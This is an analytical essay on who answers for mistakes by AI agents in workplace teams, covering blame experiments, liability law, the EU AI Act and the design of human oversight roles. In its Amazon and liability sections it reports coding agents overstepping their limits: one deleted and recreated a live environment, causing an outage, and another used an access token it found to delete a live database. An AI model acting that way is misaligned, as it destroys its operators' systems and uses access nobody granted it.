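Accident histories can't show whether the operator would have been blamed less for the same failure with a human partner. Nyilasy and colleagues tested roughly this question in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, with 1,801 people across four experiments. Participants read about a bank employee who was "teamed up" with either an AI system or a colleague to assess loan applications. An internal audit or investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but not which partner had made it. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else.

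| Study and mistake | Person judged | Points to the person, AI partner | Points to the person, human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discriminatory lending | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3. Loans too large to repay | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
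| 4. Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4. Discriminatory lending | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, the person got 7 to 13 points more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. Measured in standard deviations (the effect size, d), these gaps range from small to fairly large. (The paper's summary table gives the largest gap as 14 points, but this looks like an error, because the effect size and the overall result for that study both fit 13.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. People assigned about the same share for falsifying a client's finances as for a filing error that made another team work some overtime.

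The result for people judging themselves is the most surprising, since people usually deflect blame. With a human partner, participants gave themselves a little less than half of the responsibility in all three comparisons. With an AI partner, they gave themselves more. In the first study their share rose most of the way to half, so they still put slightly more responsibility on the AI system than on themselves. In the other two it rose above half.

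People also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the second study, most answers fell fairly near the middle of the scale when people judged two employees, but they were much more scattered when one partner was an AI. A clerk working with an AI therefore can't count on colleagues to agree about who was at fault.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each partner seemed to act independently. In the second study, participants rated the person as far more autonomous than the AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants credited the AI system with less of a mind than a human colleague, but those ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Having an AI partner also did not make people feel that their self-worth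 was threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility rather than more.

The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so someone who had put most of the responsibility on the employee might have described the employee as freer in order to be consistent. More than half of the gap also remained after the researchers controlled for autonomy.

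Nyilasy and colleagues think that participants should have split the responsibility evenly, because the scenario gave them no reason to favour either partner. That is true of two employees, but less clear when only one partner can owe the bank a duty. The first study asked which party was "more responsible for the outcome", and a participant could take this to mean who caused the mistake, who deserved blame or whose job it was to prevent it. Giving the employee 65 points could be unfair as a judgement about cause but reasonable as a judgement about duty.

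The sliders also let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI system, so any responsibility they withheld from the system went automatically to the employee. They could not blame the bank, the vendor or the manager who had paired the employee with the system. The participants were US residents recruited online who imagined a mistake in a bank and had no job or bonus at stake. The researchers posted their data but did not preregister the studies, which would have committed them to an analysis in advance. It is reassuring that all six results were in the same direction, but they came from a single research group and one setting.

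### Experiments in which the machine gets more blame

Other research suggests the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff for the claim that people blame an AI system more than a person for the same error. In the more recent experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the "AI employee" description led some managers to shift accountability from themselves to the AI system.

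Team framing is one possible reason for the disagreement, but it seems unlikely to explain why the person got more of the blame in the loan experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people who think of a team consider each member's role and constraints, and are then slower to blame the machine. However, all of their participants read about a team, so the study didn't test this. Wiles and colleagues varied the description, and where the more collegial version had any effect, it shifted responsibility towards the AI system.

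The results fit better with the explanation that blame depends on how clear the cause is. The managers knew that the errors were already in the drafts they received and that their job was to find them. In the loan scenarios, nobody could tell who had gone wrong. People may readily blame a machine when its mistake is plain, and otherwise blame whoever is normally responsible at work. This would also fit the Therac-25 case, where investigators had found the software error before the public heard about the accidents.

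The AI system's autonomy could explain the same pattern. The managers' "AI employee" wrote drafts by itself, while the loan scenarios described no independent work by the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that their effect might reverse if the AI system had broad authority or the person had to follow a fixed procedure. Neither team varied autonomy and clarity separately, so these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. An experiment could do so with four versions of one wrong payment, varying whether the agent can pay or only advise and whether readers can tell from the log who erred. Both explanations predict that people will blame the invoice agent more than the AI system in the loan studies, because the invoice agent makes payments itself and leaves a record of them.

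Feeling responsible beforehand is different from accepting blame afterwards. The review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "moral outsourcing", in which people under pressure defer ethical and legal responsibility to a system that appears objective. A clerk could rely on the agent's "order matched" and still accept the blame when the forgery is discovered. The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggests that feeling responsible may not prevent the mistake.

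### Amazon and "user error"

In real workplaces, the cause of a failure is often unclear and disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had contributed to outages at Amazon. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with a December 2025 incident in which engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

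Amazon replied that the incident was caused by user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not by AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person working by hand. According to Amazon, the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

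A similar argument followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss them. Fortune (2026) later noted that CNBC had also seen internal documents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

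The two accounts of the December outage could both be right, since Amazon's statement does not dispute that Kiro made the changes. In that case, someone gave the agent too much access and the agent used it to delete a working environment. Either better access controls or a more cautious choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have deleted the environment.

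Blaming "user error" also leaves out the people who decided what checks engineers had to follow. The tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and needed no second person's approval, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Retraining would have been enough for one careless user, so the new requirement suggests that Amazon also saw a weakness in its own procedures.

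Amazon names no engineer in its public statements, so this is not a moral crumple zone in the full sense. But blaming "user error" protects the tool's reputation in much the same way, and Amazon sells such tools to its cloud customers. Most of the outside evidence comes from unnamed employees and leaked documents, so it doesn't establish how large a part the AI tools played.

### Blame that tracks control

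Blame matches control when it depends on what people could see, what they could change, and whether a competent person in their position would have prevented the harm. By this test, Vasquez deserved some blame and the Therac-25 technicians deserved none. The Three Mile Island operators fall in between because they controlled the pumps but lacked the information to use them well.

The clerk who glanced at the forged invoice could fit any of these cases. If the screen showed a warning about the new account number and the clerk was watching television, the case resembles Vasquez's. If the screen showed only that the order and delivery matched, the clerk could have stopped the payment but had no reason to, and most of the blame should go to whoever designed the check. An observer who knows only that the clerk opened the invoice can't tell which case it is, and the loan experiments suggest that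 many observers will tend to blame the clerk.

None of these experiments tested the effect of a company formally naming one person as responsible for an AI system. That person would probably attract even more blame, since people would have an obvious target. This is a reason to be cautious about accepting the role, but the role is still worth filling, because an owner can explain a failure without having been at fault for it. Before agreeing, a prospective owner should find out whether they will be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it in time, because an owner who can do neither will mainly be there to take the blame.

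The company also suffers if the named person accepts blame too readily. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that putting too much responsibility on the employee can distort what an organisation learns from a failure. If the clerk apologises and the finance director closes the matter, the agent will keep paying into changed accounts. An incident form that offers only "user error" and "system error" encourages this, for the same reason as the two-ended slider in the loan experiments. The form should also ask who set the agent's permissions, who decided how many invoices the clerk had to check, and what the clerk's screen showed at the time.

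## Who answers in law for what the AI member does

An AI agent is software, and the law treats it as neither an employee nor a person, even if its team calls it an employee or a teammate. An employee is a human being with legal rights and duties. A company isn't human, but the law treats it as a person that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. If the real supplier sues over the forged $8,000 invoice, it will have to sue a company or a human being.

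Calling the AI agent a team member could still matter as evidence. A company that has told its suppliers to treat the agent as a member of staff may find it harder to argue later that the agent had no authority to make agreements.

### Legal personhood

No country appears to treat an AI system as a person that can be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. SKAI is a voting member of the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, but a vote alone doesn't give it money to pay damages or let anyone sue it.

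At least nine US state legislatures have introduced or passed bills denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists twelve states with such bills, and lists Tennessee's as passed, while The Regulatory Review lists it as pending. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). It would probably rule out a board seat like SKAI's.

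Both surveys call these laws premature, but at least on liability, legislators have a good reason to be wary of personhood. If the agent could be the defendant, a company could leave its riskiest payments to a legal person with no money. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on AI and liability, includes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who profit from developing AI might avoid paying for the harm it does.

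### Four routes to compensation

The details differ between countries, but someone who has lost money can usually consider four kinds of claim.

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant has to show | Can the defendant win by having taken care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever made the promise | A promise and a breach of it | Usually not |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | A duty of care, a failure to take care, and a resulting loss | Yes |
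| Employer's liability | The employer | A wrong by an employee in the course of the job | Not by the employer's care alone |
| Product liability | The maker | A defect that caused a kind of damage the rules cover | Often not |

The supplier's best claim over the forged invoice is under its contract with the company, which promised to pay for the goods. Money sent to a fraudster doesn't normally settle that debt, and the supplier doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Some US courts, however, put such a loss on whichever side could more easily have prevented it, which may be the supplier if the fraudster had broken into its email. If the company has to pay the supplier, it can try to recover the $8,000 from the agent's vendor, but the vendor probably wrote its contract with the company to limit its own liability.

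Negligence matters more when nobody has broken a promise. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a supplier that the company is about to place a large order, and the supplier spends $5,000 on materials. The supplier would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. A court would then look at whether anyone had tested the agent's messages, read a sample of them or restricted what the agent could confirm.

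Two articles for the legal news service Law360 suggest opposite worries about this route. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. If harm occurs despite reasonable care, the company owes nothing in negligence, and the supplier bears the $5,000 loss.

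Causation is also harder to prove when an agent acts through many systems. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes agents that act across dozens of services in one session, which produces long, branching and partly opaque chains of cause and effect. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident from April 2026 with several possible defendants. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, hit a problem with its credentials in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database. A customer who lost bookings might blame whoever left the token there, whoever gave it the power to delete, the maker of the coding tool or the developer of the underlying model.

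Product liability is the obvious route to the last two, but it would rarely help the invoice company, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage. Courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but only human beings can claim under it. What counts as a defect in a learning system is also somewhat unclear. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad weld, rather than a design defect. That would help US claimants, who often have to show that a safer design was available to prove a design defect, but not to prove a manufacturing defect.

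### Employer's liability without an employee's wrong

An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in the US, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). If a clerk carelessly emails one supplier's bank details to another supplier, the company is liable because the clerk was negligent.

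If the agent sends the same email, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' negligence doesn't apply. The agent isn't an employee, and since it isn't a legal person, it can't owe anyone a duty of care or breach one. The injured supplier has to show that some person was careless, perhaps in setting up the agent or checking its messages. A company could therefore reduce its liability for an identical mistake by replacing a clerk with software. That is a strange result, and it leaves the loss with a supplier who had no say in the replacement.

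Some scholars would close this gap by treating AI systems like human employees or agents. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes applying *respondeat superior* to AI systems, so that those who put them to work pay for the damage they do. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, discusses the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat AI systems as employees of a corporation for this purpose. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI and Liability*, say that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it. They reason that a company would be liable for errors made by people it hired to write summaries, so it should also be liable for errors when software writes the summaries.

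The analogy makes the company liable for the agent's wrongs, but it doesn't provide a standard for deciding when the agent has done wrong. One possible test is whether a careful clerk would have made the same mistake. This works for a misdirected email, but less well for errors that no clerk would make, or for a forgery so good that every clerk would have paid it. The alternative is to make the company pay for any harm the agent causes, but then it would owe more for blameless mistakes by its software than for blameless mistakes by its clerks.

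Employers are also not liable when an employee acts for purposes of their own, such as a delivery driver who takes the van on holiday. If courts applied that exception to AI agents, a company might argue that an agent which picked up an access token it had not been given was acting outside the course of its employment. This would give the people who supplied the agent's tools and access an excuse in the cases where it had behaved worst. Anyone who adopts the employment analogy should probably leave out this exception.

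Agency law, the wider body of rules about people who act for others, is also hard to apply to software. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This is a good objection to relying on the agent's own motives, but liability can still give the company a reason to limit what the agent does. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that an AI agent may have "shadow principals" besides the user it appears to serve. Lee finds that agency law lacks adequate tools for them, but would adapt it rather than abandon it. The invoice agent's vendor might be a shadow principal, since it can change the agent's behaviour with an update.

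Others think the existing rules need less work. Herbosch calls for targeted refinements to the law on compensation for harm, and rejects the common view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for that law to handle. The law firm Jones Walker describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that a machine's autonomy no longer poses a legal puzzle once courts define intent by its function. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. This argument helps with claims that require intent, but most mistakes in accounts payable are accidental.

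### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the Google ruling

Courts and tribunals can avoid the analogy by treating what a company's software tells people as the company's own statement. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights with the airline after a grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that said they couldn't claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for what the chatbot had said.

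The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

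The principle is sound, but the case supports it only weakly. Decisions of this tribunal don't bind the courts, and Air Canada supplied no information about its chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system. Sookman also cites a later report that the chatbot was not built with AI.

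Courts had reached similar results with much older machines. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), which Sookman discusses, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the court wrote, reasoning that a computer operates only on the information and directions that human programmers give it. That poorly describes an agent built on a language model, which regularly does things nobody specified. If the invoice agent accepted a supplier's higher price today, a court would probably still hold the company to it, but a better reason would be that the company chose to let the agent accept prices.

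On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements and held it directly liable for them (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources made the connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument and, according to Schneier, described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities."

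Both cases were about false statements, and neither involved software that moved money. This may explain why two PYMNTS articles from the summer of 2026 sound so different. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question in its title wide open. Two weeks later, *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. The reasoning should extend fairly easily to payments, because the bank receives an instruction from the company's account and does not deal with the agent as such. US regulators seem unlikely to resist. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

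### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, puts the main point of *Moffatt* into statute. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

The statute still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation or foreseeability, any other affirmative defence, and evidence that another "person or entity" was partly at fault. If a supplier in California sued the invoice company for negligence, the company could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a clever forgery, or that the supplier had let the fraudster into its email, but it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to pay.

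Legislators added the list of remaining defences after TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about an AI system. Such a reading would have been unfair to careful companies, since how a system works may be the best evidence of what its users could have foreseen.

The statute probably changes few outcomes. When the bill was before the Senate, the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence, and cited *Moffatt* as a case in which one had tried it. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." The statute doesn't make the company liable for everything the agent does, because the supplier still has to prove negligence or some other claim. But it seems to rule out the argument that an agent was acting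 outside the company's business. It also leaves only people and organisations to share the fault, whereas participants in the loan experiments could assign part of it to the AI system.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

Liability rules apply after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties in advance on "deployers", organisations that use AI systems in their work, but most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

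The European Commission's *Article 26* requires such a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

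These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, for all AI systems (in a softer form since July 2026) |
| December 2, 2027 | Deployer duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
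| August 2, 2028 | Deployer duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Private companies are exempt from the duties for a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, so a company that relies on this exemption should monitor its vendor's updates.

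The EU AI Act's *Annex III* does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use, so the agent in the example is probably not high-risk. The credit-scoring model that a clerk consults before deciding on a loan would be high-risk if the borrowers are individuals rather than companies. So would a system that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or monitors and evaluates their performance. The Act's AI literacy duty covers the invoice agent either way, but under the 2026 amendment companies only have to take measures to support AI literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

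Joining a team could move an ordinary agent into the high-risk class. The invoice agent handles every clerk's entries, so it has the data to work out who is slow or makes mistakes. Someone may then suggest that it assign the difficult invoices to the most reliable clerks. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, lists a system that assigns work to a law firm's associates in this way as high-risk. A system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to a misrouted one is outside the category, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even when a manager makes the final decision, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a company evaluates its workers.

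### What the law leaves to the company

All of these rules make the company liable, and most apply to no one else. A supplier could sometimes sue a careless clerk personally, but it will usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money and probably insurance.

The AI Act comes closest to regulating who answers inside the company, because it requires human overseers with real authority. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight, and does not specify which manager answers for the agent or who may question that manager. Some industries have more detailed expectations, such as those in the OCC's framework for bank examiners, but the invoice company has to write its own rule.

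Putting an AI agent on the team chart doesn't establish who answers for it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies asked about human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. A line from the agent to the accounts-payable manager doesn't show whether the manager has agreed to answer for the agent or must explain its errors to the finance director.

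AB 316 also has no effect inside the company. A manager in California can still tell the finance director that the agent did it, and the director can accept that and end the inquiry. The company could adopt the same rule for its own inquiries. Staff could still explain that nobody could have foreseen the forgery or that another department had failed to pass on a warning, but the company would not accept "the agent decided to pay" as an explanation.

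## Dividing duties among owner, overseer and user

A company that won't accept "the agent decided to pay" as an explanation needs people who have agreed to answer for its payments. NIST asks organisations to differentiate the human roles around an AI system, but lets them decide what those roles are. The invoice company can manage with five roles. Here, "vendor" means the business that provides the agent, because "supplier" already means the firms that send invoices.

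| Role | What they must know | What they may stop or change | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner: answers for the use of the agent | Its purpose, limits, error rate and unsolved problems | Any part of its use, within limits the finance director has set | Finance director |
| Overseer: monitors the agent and can intervene | How it fails, and how to check a payment against evidence it did not supply | Any payment, or the whole agent, but not its limits | Owner, or the finance director if the owner overrules a stop |
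| User: works beside the agent | What it does and does not check | Their own entries, and any invoice they doubt | Overseer, for anything about the agent |
| Vendor: builds and maintains the agent | How the company uses it | The software, after notice to the owner | Owner, under the contract |
| Independent reviewer: tests the agent and the oversight | The written arrangement, the logs and past mistakes | Nothing directly | Finance director |

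The owner should be one named person, as Lim recommended in the RAND commentary. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name that person for every agent in its critical processes without phoning someone first. NIST also suggests that staff formally acknowledge their roles, and being listed on a team chart doesn't count as acknowledgement. It wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The owner therefore answers for how the agent runs, and the finance director answers for how much risk the company told the owner to take.

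The overseer can stop the agent without asking anyone, but only the owner can restart it. A mistaken restart could cost the company far more than the one or two late payments caused by a mistaken stop.

According to NIST, some organisations keep testers independent of developers and have them report through the risk department or directly to executives, which helps counter groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy. In a small company with no risk department, an accountant from another part of the business could do the job in a few afternoons a year, provided they did not choose the agent and the owner can't edit their findings.

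### In the loop and on the loop

An overseer's daily work depends mostly on whether the agent has to wait for their approval. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two arrangements in the OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners. Human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene".

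An overseer in the loop decides on each payment, and their typical mistake is to approve a bad one. An overseer on the loop chooses where to look and typically errs by missing something. If an overseer in the loop is ill, invoices pile up but no money is misspent, whereas an agent with an overseer on the loop would keep making payments that nobody is checking.

A stop button is practical only if the overseer has time to use it. If payments leave within seconds and the bank can't recall them, an overseer watching a screen can't prevent the loss. The company could hold each day's payments until four o'clock, which would give the overseer several hours to use the button.

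The team handles about 100 invoices each working day. At three minutes each, approving all of them would take five hours. Checking one in ten would take half an hour, but if one per cent of payments are wrong, the sample would include only about two of the month's 20 wrong payments. An overseer who caught errors at the same 42 per cent rate as most managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues would find fewer than one of those two on average. Checking a small random sample can slowly reveal that the agent is getting worse, but it is unlikely to catch any particular wrong payment. The company therefore needs some payments approved in advance, chosen according to what a mistake would cost.

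### Green's objection to oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably.

An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Discretion does little good if people can't tell when the algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. "Meaningful" oversight usually means the power to overrule, an explanation of the output, and an instruction not to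 rely on it too much. Green cites studies in which explanations increased trust even in wrong recommendations, and in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe enough to adopt. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it. Instead, critics object less because a human is supposed to check the system, and that person later takes the blame, as in a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

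Policymakers still rely on having a human in the loop. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes this as the default safeguard in the current wave of US rules for government AI.

Green's main argument is that organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. This is a serious problem for predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Invoices are different, because a phone call will usually establish whether a bank account belongs to the supplier. The overseer doesn't need better judgement than the agent if they have information that it lacks. But a clerk who reads "order matched, delivery matched" and clicks "approve" has no such information, so Green's argument fully applies.

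### Testing, slowing down or withholding the agent

One reply to Green is to test whether the overseer can do the job. The reviewer could plant 20 faulty invoices among genuine ones, block their payment, and count how many the overseer catches. The reviewer should also count the good invoices that the overseer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every faulty one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly defines appropriate reliance as following the AI system's advice when it is good and not when it is bad. An overseer who catches 15 of the 20 has a measured rate of 75 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The test can therefore expose oversight that hardly works, but can't rank two competent clerks. If both clerks fail badly, the company should try changing the task before replacing them.

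Another reply is to limit how much each person has to check. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that speed, a clerk could approve the month's 2,000 invoices in 40 minutes. An hourly cap on approvals would prevent this, as long as the remaining invoices wait instead of going through unchecked.

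Extra time doesn't prevent every error, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and overturning a correct judgement in 38 (about 7 per cent of all assessments). Time pressure didn't change that rate but seemed to make the errors larger. Green considers it promising to ask people for their own judgement first. These experts had already given theirs, so the safeguard may help, but it clearly doesn't stop AI advice from overturning some correct judgements.

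Green would withhold deployment until an agency had justified the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public had reviewed and approved the case. In a company, the finance director could refuse to let the agent pay anyone until the overseer had passed a test on the agent's work. The company can gather evidence before the agent causes any losses by having it prepare payments for a month while clerks still check and send them. These requirements would be excessive for an agent that orders stationery but are reasonable for one with access to the company's bank account.

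### Whether accountability improves checking

A duty table is more useful if people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 2000 with a simulated flight task and an imperfect automated aid. People showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 study with professional pilots, members of the same group found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people already.

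Both studies predate language models, and the newer evidence is mostly indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. So on the invoice team, rejecting a payment should take no more clicks than approving it.

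*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and stronger among online workers with nothing at stake. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review properly explains much of the difference. That would support holding reviewers accountable, but the experts also knew more about their tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

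In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers read that a human employee had written the drafts. Among managers whose organisations had AI agents on a chart, this description raised the accountability they assigned to themselves by 6 points compared with the tool description, and raised the F1 score by 0.05, whereas the AI-employee description lowered both. Accountability and checking thus moved together, which fits Wiles's explanation to HCAMag that people read through a ChatGPT draft before sending it because their name is at the bottom. But managers assigned accountability after the review, so those who had found few errors may have wanted to share the blame.

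Feeling responsible also does not ensure that people find errors, as the circuit-board experiment showed. *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 138 people on how generative AI affects users' sense of ownership and responsibility, and recommends designs that preserve their sense of accountability. Such designs may be worthwhile, but they do not replace counting errors. Among the newer studies, only Nosratabadi's content-moderation experiment on effort varied accountability itself. Accountability probably helps people who have the time and information to check properly, but the evidence is too limited for a company to rely on it without the planted invoices.

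### Singapore's framework for agents

The most detailed official guidance on these duties is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The government launched it at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to the digital ministry MDDI's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current text is version 1.5.

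IMDA starts from the principle that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' actions". It divides the work among leaders, who set permitted uses and limits; product teams, who build, test and monitor; security teams; and users, who follow the policies and report problems. At PwC Singapore, which has an agentic system for drafting reports, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring that oversight exists. A risk team advises on controls, the developers manage model changes, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This closely resembles the five-role scheme, except that PwC's description includes nobody who tests the specialists.

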